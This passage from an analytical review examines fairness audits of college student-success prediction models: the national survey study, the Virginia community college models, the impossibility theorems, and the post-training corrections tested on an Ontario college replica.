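One common explanation is that the training data include too few successful Black and Hispanic students for the models to learn what predicts their success. Gándara and colleagues tested this by reweighting, which makes some past students count more than others during training. In the standard formula, a graduate's weight is the graduation rate of the whole sample divided by that of her group. If 74 percent of all students graduate but only 63 percent of Black students do, each Black graduate counts as about 1.2 students. The same formula, applied to the rates of not graduating, gives each Black student who did not graduate a weight of about 0.7.

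Reweighting did not reduce the gaps, and the researchers concluded that a shortage of examples of successful students was not a key source of bias. The test does not establish this, because reweighting counts the same 59 graduates more heavily without adding information about the many kinds of students who succeed.

Anahideh and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because they estimated missing answers instead of dropping the students, which raised the number of Black students from 94 to 566. With the added records, which were partly guesses, the gaps in predicted success and in missed students widened, while the gap in false alarms hardly changed.

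Another explanation is that some inputs predict less well for some groups. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, cite research showing that SAT and ACT scores predict college performance more accurately for white and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. They add that models usually leave out factors that may matter especially to minority students, such as family support and how welcome they feel on campus. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either one, for example by dropping the test scores and measuring the gaps again.

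Differences in base rates would produce a gap in wrong predictions of failure even if every input worked equally well for everyone. Suppose that 90 percent of students with strong first-year grades graduate and 40 percent of those with weak grades do, whatever their race, and that a model predicts failure for everyone with weak grades. In a group where 80 of 100 students have strong grades, the model wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who graduate, or 10 percent. In a group where only 50 of 100 have strong grades, it wrongly flags 20 of the 65 who graduate, or 31 percent. The model makes the opposite error more often in the first group, where it misses 40 percent of the students who do not graduate, compared with 14 percent in the second.

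This invented model treats students with the same grades identically, yet its errors look much like those in the national survey. Jeong, Wu and colleagues proved a related result for models of school students' math performance. Choosing the most accurate model can give white and Asian students more benefit of the doubt, and similar accuracy across groups can hide this. So a gap in false alarms does not by itself show that a model misjudges anyone's record. The gap may arise because one group has weaker grades, which Gándara and colleagues trace to segregated schools, unequal funding and other discrimination.

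### Corrections before training

The researchers measured fairness in four ways. Statistical parity requires the models to predict success for the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires that students who succeed be wrongly predicted to fail at the same rate in each group. Predictive equality requires that students who don't succeed be wrongly predicted to succeed at the same rate in each group, and equalized odds requires both. The researchers then tried two corrections that change the training data and two that change the training process.

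Besides reweighting, they tried a method called the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the inputs so that they no longer reveal a student's race. In its full form, a Black student with the middle test score among Black students gets the same adjusted score as a white student with the middle score among white students. In the early version of the paper, which gives detailed results for each correction with random forests, this method made predictions fairer for Black students and less fair for Hispanic students. The model also wrongly predicted failure for fewer successful white students, which increased the white advantage that the method was supposed to remove.

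One likely reason is that the corrections could handle only two groups, so the researchers had to combine white and Asian students into one group and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into the other. A correction can therefore shrink the gap between the combined groups while making predictions worse for one of the groups inside them.

### Corrections during training

Exponentiated gradient reduction sets a limit on the gap between groups and penalizes the model during training for exceeding it. In the early version it made no significant difference for white, Black or Hispanic students. The other method, the meta fair classifier, searches for the best model that satisfies a chosen definition of fairness. It reduced all four kinds of unfairness for Hispanic students but made predictions less fair for Black students on two of the four measures. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points,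 which is odd because restricting a model normally makes it slightly less accurate.

The published article is more optimistic than the early version. It reports that the corrections generally show promise and work better when made during training than beforehand, though none eliminated the disparities. Gándara and Anahideh give the most striking example, in which correction during training cut the false alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21 percent to about 2 percent.

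That would be a large improvement if the missed-student rate had stayed low, but they do not report what happened to it. A model that predicts success for everyone has a false alarm rate of zero but misses every student who needs help.

The same team also built its own correction, FairMARS, described in *Fair Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines for Ensuring Equity and Transparency* (Haghighat, Gándara and colleagues, 2024). FairMARS adapts a method that fits a line made of straight pieces and chooses where the line should bend. The ordinary method picks the bends that minimize the total squared error. FairMARS minimizes that total plus λ times the average gap between each group's error and everyone else's, so a larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

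Haghighat and colleagues tested FairMARS on 1,186 records from the same survey, this time predicting grade point averages. The correction left the gap in average squared error for Black students unchanged at 0.016 and changed the other groups' gaps by at most 0.001. An uncorrected decision tree had a gap of 0.006 for Black students, although it was less accurate overall. Gándara and Anahideh nevertheless recommend FairMARS to colleges as performing "exceptionally well" on both accuracy and fairness, which these results do not support. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Fair Prediction of College-Student Success Using Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* (2022), a federal grant record, lists the audit and FairMARS as products of the same $299,461 award.

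Gándara and colleagues did not test corrections that adjust a model's predictions after training, the kind that McConvey and colleagues studied at an Ontario college. Gándara's team considered such corrections less effective and more controversial, because they openly change students' results according to race.

### When a gloomier forecast brings more help

Gándara and colleagues distinguish statistical unfairness, meaning unequal predictions or error rates, from the practical unfairness that follows when a college acts on them. If a college used the models for admissions, it could reject a capable student whom they wrongly predicted would fail. But if it offers tutoring or advising to everyone the models predict will fail, the same student gets extra help.

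If colleges use the predictions to offer help, the students with most reason to complain are those who need it but are not flagged. Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker took this view in an earlier audit, *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions* (2019). By that standard, the national results favor Black and Hispanic students. Of every 100 Black students, 37 were not going to graduate, and the models would flag 25 of them for help. Of every 100 white students, 24 were not going to graduate, and the models would flag only 8. Gándara and Anahideh acknowledged this in 2025, warning that such models could send resources to minority students who don't need them while overlooking white and Asian students at greater risk.

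This argument holds only if the help is useful, but Gándara and colleagues warn that advisers may come to treat minority students as less likely to succeed.

### From a 2002 survey to today's software

Most students in the survey started college around 2004, so the study can't show how accurate predictions are for students today. The researchers also built their own models from survey answers instead of a college's records, so they didn't test a product that any college uses. A national model also ignores differences between colleges. If Black students more often attend colleges where few students of any race graduate, some of the racial gap might disappear in a model built for a single college. The gap might also grow if that college has served its Black students especially badly.

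No direct replication appears to have been published by late 2026, and the findings of related studies are mixed. Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), in *Are algorithms biased in education?*, found that bias in two community college models could leave at-risk Black students with less help than white students at lower risk. Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, found that ordinary logistic regression, particularly with ACT scores, tended to be fairer across groups than a more complex model designed for fairness. That casts some doubt on the advice to correct for bias during training, though ACT has an interest in the finding.

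## Virginia's community colleges: one model, two opposite findings of bias

The national test included few Black students and relied on survey answers instead of a college's own records. Virginia's community colleges keep statewide records on hundreds of thousands of students, and Bird and colleagues used them to look for racial bias in the kind of model a college could run itself. They released a working paper in February 2023 and published the study in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management in 2025. Their models were too pessimistic about Black students by one common measure and too optimistic by another.

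### Two models from the same records

The course model predicts whether a student will earn an A, B or C in a course. Bird and colleagues counted a D as failure, along with an F or a withdrawal, because a D does not satisfy some program requirements and other colleges usually do not accept it for transfer. They had 5,168,903 records, each for one student in one course, from spring 2014 to fall 2019. They trained the model on the terms up to fall 2018 and tested it on 754,209 records from 2019. Students succeeded in about 76 percent of all the records.

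The 287 predictors include the student's credits and past grades, but also the average grade the instructor gives. A student who signs up with a strict grader therefore gets a worse score than she would with a lenient one.

The degree model predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years, as 34 percent did. It has 294 predictors. Bird and colleagues trained it on 323,182 students who first enrolled between summer 2007 and spring 2012, and tested it on 62,618 who enrolled over the following year. Both models are logistic regressions, and neither includes race in its basic version.

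No adviser saw these scores, so the study shows which students a college would have flagged but not whether flagging them would have helped. A trial at Piedmont, a Virginia community college, was designed to test that.

Bird and colleagues classed a student as likely to fail if her predicted chance of success was below the average for past students. For the course model the average was 75.4 percent, so a student with a 70 percent chance of passing counted as a predicted failure. This very low bar for a flag explains why about half the students the course model flagged went on to pass. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the other rates that Bird and colleagues reported.

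| | Course model: white | Course model: Black | Degree model: white | Degree model: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 80% | 69% | 39% | 22% |
| Flagged | 21% | 33% | 59% | 79% |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| Missed-student rate | 48% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| Flagged students who fail | 49% | 56% | 87% | 90% |
| Unflagged students who fail | 12% | 18% | 24% | 32% |

Among students who succeed, Black students are much more likely than white students to have been needlessly flagged as at risk. This agrees with the national test by Gándara and colleagues. A college that judged its model by these rates would conclude that the model underrates Black students.

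The last two rows suggest the reverse. Among students whom the model puts in the same category, Black students fail more often. Bird and colleagues confirmed this for the course model by comparing students within narrow bands of the score, each two percentile points wide. White students passed more often than Black students in nearly every band. If a college had flagged the 30 percent of students with the lowest scores, 53.8 percent of the flagged white students would have passed, compared with 47.2 percent of the flagged Black students. So the score understates Black students' risk, and a college working from it would help some white students ahead of Black students who were more likely to fail. (In the working paper's discussion, Bird and colleagues at one point write that the models underestimate Black students' performance at the cut-off, which contradicts their own results and is probably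 a slip.)

### How both findings can be true

Suppose a college has two groups of 1,000 students.

| | Flagged | Flagged and fail | Not flagged | Not flagged and fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 100 | 800 | 120 |
| Group B | 500 | 300 | 500 | 100 |

In group A, the model flags 100 of the 780 students who succeed, a false alarm rate of 13 percent. In group B, it flags 200 of the 600 who succeed, or 33 percent. A successful student in group B is more than twice as likely to get a needless warning.

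But 60 percent of the flagged students in group B fail, compared with 50 percent in group A. Among unflagged students, 20 percent in group B fail, compared with 15 percent in group A. An adviser who has time for one more student, and has to choose between a flagged student from each group, should choose the one from group B, but the flags don't distinguish between the two.

The two measures divide by different numbers. The false alarm rate is the share of successful students whom the model flagged, and nobody knows which students will succeed until the term is over. The failure rate among flagged students is the share of students on the adviser's list who fail, and the adviser has that list during the term. Group B has a high false alarm rate mainly because the model flags half the group, and it flags that many because 40 percent of group B fail, compared with 22 percent of group A.

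### Why no score can pass every test

The same dispute had already arisen over COMPAS, a criminal justice tool that Angwin's team at ProPublica had criticized for its false alarms about Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that they had to conflict because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants.

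Her argument rests on an equation that holds for any set of flags. Put in terms of students, with *p* as the share of a group that fails, it is:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × (1 − missed-student rate)

For group B this gives 0.40/0.60 × 200/300 × 0.75, or 33 percent, as before. If the college redesigned its model so that in both groups half of all flags were wrong and 40 percent of the failing students were missed, only *p* would still differ between the groups. The false alarm rate would then have to be 17 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. The college could make the two rates equal only by letting the share of wrong flags differ between the groups, or by missing a larger share of the failing students in one group than in the other.

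*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It sets out three conditions for a fair score: the score is calibrated within each group, students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and students who succeed also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups fail at the same rate.

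In a calibrated model, a group's average risk score equals *p*, the share of the group that fails. If the students who fail have an average score of *x* and those who succeed have an average score of *y*, the group's average is also *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Setting this equal to *p* gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same *p*, unless the model is perfect, in which case *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the right-hand side is undefined.

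The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including an adviser's judgment of which students are at risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold even approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' failure rates are nearly equal. Failure rates for Virginia's Black and white students differ widely on both outcomes, so any score for them will be open to some complaint of bias.

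Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and Castillo (2021), in *Predicting Early Dropout*, came up against this with a calibrated model of university dropout. The model missed students who would drop out at about the same rate in each group. They did not report similar rates of false alarms, where one would expect a difference given the theorem.

The total amount of unfairness does depend on the model. Miscalibration is the gap in failure rates between students from different groups with the same score, and imbalance is the gap in average scores between students from different groups with the same outcome. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) proved that these two kinds of unfairness, weighted by how many students of both groups each gap affects, add up to the model's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of those who fail and its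 share of those who succeed. They call this sum the total unfairness budget. The result requires a score that is right on average across all students.

If the model in the two-group example predicts a 57 percent risk of failure for every flagged student and 17 percent for every unflagged student, matching the overall failure rates of those two categories, its mean squared error is 0.177. Group B makes up 65 percent of the students who fail and 43 percent of those who succeed, so the budget is about 0.037. Of that, 0.015 is miscalibration and 0.022 is imbalance.

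If the college corrects the miscalibration by giving each group its own scores, the error barely falls, and the sum of miscalibration and imbalance is still about 0.037. All of it is now imbalance, which has grown by two thirds. This makes the two findings in Virginia awkward for a college, because raising Black students' risk scores to match how often they fail widens the gap in scores between Black and white students who succeed. Only better prediction reduces the sum, and a correction that makes the model less accurate increases it.

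### When the flag brings help, and when it brings harm

A college cannot satisfy every measure, so it has to choose based on what it does with the students the model flags. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) offer a rule of thumb in *Aequitas*, a free toolkit for checking models for bias. They recommend looking at false alarms if the action could hurt people, and at the people the model missed if it mostly helps them.

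That advice is sound, but it doesn't settle what to count when a model is used to offer help. Saleiro and colleagues suggest two measures, the share of failing students whom the model missed and the share of unflagged students who fail. Virginia's course model misses 48 percent of failing white students and 40 percent of failing Black students, which looks worse for white students. But 18 percent of unflagged Black students fail, compared with 12 percent of unflagged white students, which looks worse for Black students.

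Bird and colleagues settle the question by looking at the students just above and just below the cut-off. Advisers have a fixed number of places, so the choice of model matters most to these students. If the score is calibrated, they are about equally likely to fail, whatever their race. If it understates Black students' risk, the college turns away a Black student to make room for a white student who was less likely to fail. This seems the right test when scarce help goes to the students at highest risk. But it assumes that those students would benefit most from help, which the trial of financial aid reminders in New York gives some reason to doubt.

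The false alarm rate matters more when a flag does harm, as it could in admissions or scholarships. The degree model predicts that 36 percent of the Black students who will earn a credential won't earn one, compared with 20 percent of the white students who will. If flags were used this way, calibrating the course model for Black students would make matters worse, because it would put more Black students who are going to pass the course below the cut-off.

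Bird and colleagues add that the understatement would favor Black students if a college used the degree model to pick its most promising students for an honors program. Black students with high scores would be more likely to get a place than their later results would justify.

### How many students the understatement would affect

Bird and colleagues measured the problem by comparing how often Black and white students below a given cut-off succeeded. If the Black students succeeded less often, the researchers added the next Black student on the list and removed the white student with the best score, repeating the swap until the two rates matched. The method requires knowing which students succeeded, so a college can use it to check past scores but not to correct current ones.

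For the course model, when the list covered the lowest tenth of scores, the swaps increased the number of Black students on it by 23 percent and removed 14 percent of the white students. The share of all Black students flagged would rise from 14.1 to 17.3 percent. Higher cut-offs gave nearly the same increase. For the degree model, the swaps increased the number of Black students by only 4.4 percent when the list covered the bottom half of scores, and by nearly four times that when it covered the bottom tenth. In the published version, Bird and colleagues put the difference at over five times, and found the reverse pattern in the course model.

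These figures probably exaggerate the bias, because the method compares average outcomes for all the flagged students in each group, not outcomes for students with the same score. Chouldechova points out that even when a score is well calibrated, flagged students from two groups can fail at different rates if one group's scores are lower within the flagged range. Suppose every student flagged by the degree model has either a 2 percent or a 6 percent chance of graduating, and the score gives each student's chance correctly. If 65 percent of the flagged Black students and 48 percent of the flagged white students are in the lower category, then 3.4 percent of the Black students and 4.1 percent of the white students will graduate. Bird and colleagues found these same rates among students with the lowest 30 percent of scores in the degree model, and they treated the gap as bias.

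The finding of bias in the course model still holds despite this objection, since white students also did better within narrow bands of the score. The finding for the degree model is much weaker. Bird and colleagues describe that model as better calibrated in the lower and middle parts of the range, and the gap they found there is less than one percentage point among students who nearly all left without a credential. The fourfold difference between the bottom tenth and the bottom half compares two effects that may matter little.

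### What causes the understatement

One possible cause is that the models do not include students' race. When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model, the understatement shrank considerably and accuracy stayed the same. Being Black then lowered the predicted chance of passing for a student with an otherwise identical record, for example from 75 percent to 69. Something the colleges do not record, such as money troubles or how instructors treat students, evidently differs by race and affects grades.

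In the degree model, adding race slightly increased the bias. Race's estimated effect there was about a tenth as large and could easily have been due to chance. It would lower a student's chance of graduating from 34 percent to 33, so the slight increase in bias is best read as no effect.

Fitting one degree model for Black students and another for white students made the bias much worse, probably because each model has its own bottom tenth. Exactly 10 percent of Black students fall in the bottom tenth of their model, whereas the shared model had placed many more of them there. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec had recommended including race and similar traits after studying the records of 93,457 students at another institution. The Virginia results support doing so for one model but not for the other.

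Including race in the course model would also raise the same objection as Navigate, that two students with identical records get different scores because of their race. In Virginia, including race would identify more Black students for help. A college would have to decide whether that makes the difference in scores acceptable. Accuracy cannot settle the question, because the model is equally accurate with or without race.

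Another possible cause is that "success" means different things for different students because they choose different courses. Bird and colleagues found that Black students enrolled more often in courses with high pass rates and in degree programs with low completion rates. But models fitted separately to each of the five most popular courses were about as biased as the general one, and separate models for the five most popular programs brought no consistent improvement.

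Bird and colleagues also tested whether the bias arose because the training data included too few Black students. They cut the number of other students in the data until it equaled the number of Black students. In the course model, the bias barely changed. In the degree model, it grew among the highest-risk students and stayed about the same elsewhere. Giving Black students' records more weight produced similar results. Gándara and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from a far smaller sample, and the millions of records here make it much more convincing.

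Short enrollment histories are the best-supported cause of the bias. Black students in the test data were more likely than white students to have enrolled for only one term, by 17 percent in the course sample and 25 percent in the degree sample. The bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning students. English 112, which students can rarely take in their first term, also showed much less bias than the other four popular courses.

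When a model has little information about a student, its prediction stays close to the average. With no information at all, the course model would give every student a 76 percent chance of passing, although 80 percent of white students and 69 percent of Black students pass. Its predictions would be too low for white students and too high for Black students, but its false alarm rates would be the same for both groups because every student would get the same score. Each term of grades moves a student's score away from the average and toward the student's own record.

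For a new student, the course model has her age, her course load and program, and facts about the course and the instructor, but no grades from the college, so her score depends more on what she has signed up for than on her own characteristics. Models built just for new students reduced the bias only modestly, which suggests that short histories explain only part of it. Both statewide models also ranked Black students slightly less accurately than white students, though some of the models fitted to a single degree program or college did not. Bird and colleagues suspect that college records are less informative about Black students. They suggest adding high school transcripts, surveys and activity on course websites, but did not test whether any of these would help.

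### How a student's label depends on the analyst's choice

An individual student's place on the list also depends on which model the analyst picked. Bird, Castleman and colleagues found this in *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, which compared six models on the same statewide records. Two of them, linear regression and XGBoost, disagreed about many high-risk students.

According to the fuller account in Education Next (2021), 86 percent of the students whom linear regression placed in the lowest tenth for their chance of graduating were also in the lowest tenth under logistic regression, a similar method. For a random forest and a neural network, the overlap was only half. Agreement was worse further up the ranking. In the third-lowest tenth, every pair of models had fewer than 70 percent of their students in common.

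If a college of 33,000 students switched from a random forest to a neural network, about 1,650 of the 3,300 students ranked in the lowest tenth would be replaced by others. Yet by the researchers' estimate, the number of students whose outcomes were predicted correctly would change by only about 370. A vendor could make this switch in a routine update, and the accuracy figures it shows its clients would barely change.

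Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions from models that perform almost equally well, and argue that modelers should report it routinely. Such conflicts are unsurprising among the students with the lowest scores from the degree model. Only about 4 percent of students in the lowest 30 percent of scores graduated, so most of them have nearly the same poor chances, and small changes in the model can reorder them.

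The counts in Education Next may overstate the disagreement, because a student who moves from the 9th percentile to the 11th counts as having changed tenths even though the move is small. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of people leaving prison, likewise concludes that the problem can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many equally good models mostly agree. That should reassure a college that sends the same email to everyone near the cut-off. It is less reassuring where advisers see only the 3,300 names on the list, because the student at the 11th percentile then gets nothing.

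Whether the choice of model affects students depends on how closely advisers follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in selective college admissions by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw. Colleges could run the same experiment with advisers at little cost.

Colleges can check the rest without seeing inside a vendor's model. Most of the tests in the Virginia bias study need only the raw scores and the students' eventual outcomes, and Bird and colleagues advise colleges to ask their vendors for the scores. A college could also fit a plain regression to its own records and compare the resulting list of students with the vendor's. In Virginia, plain regression was nearly as accurate as the best complex method. If a student appears on only one list, the label depends on the choice of model, and an adviser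 could look at the student's records before deciding what to do.

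## An Ontario college and the limits of correcting a vendor's scores

A college that audits its risk scores and finds them unfair still has to act, but if it bought the software, it may be able to change only the output scores. McConvey and colleagues tested how much that achieves, using the records of a public college in Ontario where two of them had already studied how staff use such scores. The earlier study, *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024), names the college as Centennial College, which has campuses across Toronto.

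### A college that runs on student fees

As public funding fell, Ontario's colleges turned to student fees. Statistics Canada's *Trends in private and public funding in Canadian colleges, 2019/2020* (2022) reports that students provided 28 percent of the colleges' revenue in 2008/09 and 54 percent in 2019/20. Most of the growth in fees came from international students, whose number rose from 14,157 in 2009 to 88,542 in 2019. By 2023/24 fees made up 64.5 percent of revenue, according to Statistics Canada's *Colleges report their largest recorded growth in revenue and expenditures* (2025), and international students often paid up to four times as much as Canadians.

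In *Ontario's Public Colleges Are Economically Dependent on International Student Tuition Fees* (2021), Ontario's Auditor General, Bonnie Lysyk, called this dependence a risky formula. In 2024 the federal government capped study permits. Centennial then closed 49 programs to new students for 2025–26, according to CP24's *Centennial College suspends 49 programs amid international student permit cap* (2025), and more closures followed. A model trained on students who arrived before the cap now has to make predictions about a different student body choosing from a different list of programs.

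### One data scientist and three colors

McConvey and Guha interviewed 33 people at the college between May and August 2023. The college had begun using its early alert system the previous academic year. The college builds the system's model with DataRobot, a commercial product that automates machine learning. One data scientist loads the college's records and sets the outcome to predict, and DataRobot cleans the data, fills in missing values, trains many models and recommends one. The data scientist said it was not possible to change the model, only to try different inputs. An earlier team had acquired DataRobot, and the current team did not know why.

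Advisers see a color rather than a student's score, with red for high risk, then yellow and green. The college counted students as "at risk" if their predicted chance of graduating was in the lowest quarter. This fixes the share of students at risk in advance, so even if the college halved its dropout rate, a quarter of its students would still be counted as at risk.

For students who had not yet started, the combination of age, program and season of application mattered most. This surprised the advisers, who had their own rules of thumb and could not tell what help these inputs called for. A director in the student support division was told that ten years of data backed the result and found it "hard to argue with that". The college decides which programs it offers and when they start, yet a red flag leads only to contact with the student.

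The data scientist would not tell the interviewers the model's accuracy, saying only that it was more than half and that a model below 60 percent would be unusable. That threshold is very low. About 74 percent of students succeeded in the records that the later experiment used, so a model that flagged nobody would have exceeded it. No one was clearly responsible for bias either. The director said, "I guess we own the project, but they own the mathematics," and trusted the data team to check for bias, while the data team relied on DataRobot's automatic check.

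### From the teachers to the business division

Spotting struggling students used to be mainly the teachers' job. At Centennial, the data office, part of the business division, now produces a list of these students for advisers to work through. Teachers had no part in designing the model, although it predicts success in their courses. One professor, at the college full-time since 2014, could only guess which data systems the model used.

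McConvey and Guha see this as part of a cycle. A college short of money adopts predictive software to spend its resources better. The software's users can improve the model only by adding data, so the college collects more about its students. Decisions increasingly require data as evidence, which strengthens the division that controls the data. That division then puts the savings into further growth.

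The interviews are good evidence that teachers had no say in who counts as at risk, but weaker evidence that the business division took power from anyone. The 33 interviewees included six data analysts but only three professors and one adviser, the system was about a year old, and McConvey was a full-time employee of the college. The director also said that the student support side had commissioned the system and pushed for it, so the business division did not simply impose it. Nothing in the study suggests that teachers who were worried about a student could no longer call an adviser.

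### Why the researchers built a replica

McConvey and colleagues could not run their corrections on the college's working system, so they built a replica. They used XGBoost, which combines decision trees, because DataRobot had also selected a tree-based model. Their data covered 168,550 records of students entering their first semester between 2008 and 2023, with 46 inputs known at entry, including age, gender, citizenship, first language and partial postal code. They used half the records to train the model, a quarter to calibrate it and set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to test the results. Once the replica was built, they treated it as locked. Their corrections could use its scores, the students' groups and past outcomes, but they could not inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it.

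The replica puts the researchers in the college's position, but its errors may differ from those of the college's system. The researchers had no scores from that system for comparison, and they offer their error rates only as a sense of scale. The earlier fieldwork shows at least one difference, as the college marked the lowest quarter of students, while the replica flags anyone with less than about an even chance of success, roughly 18 percent of students. The replica also had an easier task than a real system, because the researchers split the records at random and so tested it on students from the same years as its training data.

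The replica's AUC (area under the curve, which the Virginia studies called the c-statistic) was 0.86. This means it gives a student who won't succeed a higher risk score than one who will 86 percent of the time. That is good for a model with no college grades. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks students, and a college also has to choose a cut-off. With its final scores and cut-off, the replica misses about 47 percent of the students who do not succeed.

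### Whom the replica got wrong

Before calibration, the replica predicted success for 85.6 percent of international students and 70.4 percent of domestic students. The researchers then calibrated the scores separately for each group. The table gives the error rates after calibration, which are the starting point for the corrections.

| | Predicted to succeed, raw | Predicted to succeed, calibrated | False alarm rate | Missed-student rate |
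|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 70% | 76% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 86% | 92% | 2% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 72% | 79% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 88% | 92% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 89% | 91% | 3% | 67% |
| Women | 83% | 88% | 3% | 56% |
| Men | 71% | 77% | 7% | 41% |

The gap between domestic and international students does not by itself show bias. The published rates imply that about 84 percent of international students succeeded, compared with 66 percent of domestic students, so the gap in outcomes was wider than the gap in raw predictions. The impossibility results show that no imperfect score could have passed every fairness test with success rates that far apart.

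The errors follow the same pattern as in the national survey. The replica overpredicts success for groups that usually succeed, so a struggling student who is international or over 35 will probably not get a call. Men and younger students who succeed get more of the needless flags.

Calibration cut the number of flagged students in the test from about 9,800 to 7,400 and raised the share of failing students whom the replica missed from 38 to 47 percent. The gap in missed-student rates between domestic and international students tripled, from 4 points to 12.5, by McConvey and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it widened "slightly".

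### Six ways to adjust the scores

The researchers wrote their own versions of six published methods for correcting scores after training. Each handles one trait at a time.

- **One tuned cut-off** moves the line between "at risk" and "on track" for everyone, looking for the best mix of accuracy and equal treatment.
- **Separate recalibration** converts scores into predictions with a different formula for each group.
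- **Relabeling borderline students** leaves confident predictions alone. Students with a 40 to 60 percent chance of success count as on track if they belong to the disadvantaged group and at risk if they don't.
- **Bias scores** estimate how closely each prediction is tied to group membership and reverse those above a limit.
- **A stand-in model**, which the researchers trained on the college's records, estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions accordingly.
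- **Separate cut-offs** give each group its own line, so that the same share of every group counts as on track.

They had to drop a seventh method because it works only for traits with two groups, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing.

This is what the six did when the trait was residency:

| Correction | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed (domestic / international) | Missed-student rate (domestic / international) |
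|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% / 92% | 44% / 56% |
| One tuned cut-off | 942 | 79% / 92% | 50% / 56% |
| Separate recalibration | 0 | 76% / 92% | 44% / 56% |
| Relabeling borderline students | 1,141 | 71% / 92% | 38% / 58% |
| Bias scores | 76 | 76% / 91% | 44% / 55% |
| Stand-in model | 706 | 76% / 96% | 44% / 77% |
| Separate cut-offs | 15,485 | 47% / 44% | 16% / 9% |

Two of the methods had almost no effect. The tuned cut-off narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 12, but only by moving domestic students off the list, so it missed half of those who were going to fail.

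### When the smaller group is not the worse-off one

Two methods require one group to be labeled as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group. For residency, that was international students, whom the replica already predicted to succeed more often.

Relabeling therefore widened the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 21. The stand-in model did more harm, because all 706 predictions it changed were for international students, and it took those students off the list. This cut the number of flagged international students from about 1,490 to 780. The error rates imply that roughly four in five of the students it removed were not going to succeed. The share was about the same among all flagged international students, so the method did no better than removing students at random.

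The researchers tried again, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Relabeling then cut the gap to 8.6 points, although it missed half of the failing domestic students. The stand-in model changed nothing, because its later steps were also designed on the assumption that the disadvantaged group was a minority.

The researchers chose the rule themselves when they adapted the methods, and a college could have caught the mistake from the outputs alone by comparing predicted success for the two groups before and after. This casts doubt here on McConvey and colleagues' argument that such errors persist because a college that buys its software cannot detect or override them.

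The more basic problem is that these methods treat a prediction of success as a benefit, like an approval in lending. In an early warning system, a struggling student loses help if the model predicts that she will succeed. International students were therefore the worse-off group, since the replica missed more of those who needed a call. The rule correctly identified them as worse off but then removed flags that could have helped them.

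### Equal rates by flagging half of all students

Separate cut-offs came closest to treating the groups alike, because the researchers set them so that about half of every group would count as on track and the rest as at risk. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 at-risk students to contact in the first weeks of term.

Nearly all the damage falls on students who were doing well. The false alarm rate rises from 2 to 50 percent for international students and from 8 to 37 percent for domestic students. The share of struggling students the model misses drops steeply, but any model that flags most students will miss few of those who are struggling.

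The target contributed to this failure as much as the method did. The researchers could have set each group's cut-off to flag 18 percent of its students, which would have kept the list the same length and given each adviser about 36 students. They did not test this. The test would have shown the drawback of equal rates, since about 1,600 places on the list would have moved from domestic students to international students, who fail half as often.

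### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the figures on a college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not mean deliberate deception. A method that changes nothing has failed, but it is not fairness theatre because the dashboard figures do not look fairer either.

Their clearest case is the use of bias scores to correct for gender. Before the correction, 3 percent of successful women and 7 percent of successful men were needlessly flagged. Afterward both rates were below 1 percent, and a dashboard tracking this gap would have shown it nearly gone. But the method narrowed the gap by reversing 4,842 predictions, nearly all of them flags, which cut the list of flagged students from about 7,450 to 2,600. The missed-student rate rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to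 73 percent for men. A similar removal of flags may explain the sharp drop in needless flags for Hispanic students that Gándara and Anahideh reported.

The researchers had set the method to keep accuracy above 70 percent. Because about 74 percent of students succeed, a system that flagged nobody would have been about 74 percent accurate and met that limit. A stricter limit, or a dashboard that also showed how many students were flagged, would have revealed that the fairness was only apparent. Colleges can therefore guard against this without access to the model, provided that someone asks what happened to the struggling students.

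### What counts as failure

These error rates depend on the college's definition of success, which is completing a program within its allowable period. Everyone else counts as a failure, whether they flunked out, ran out of money, chose the wrong program or transferred to a university. The college uses this definition to manage enrollment, and it suits that purpose because all these students have stopped paying fees.

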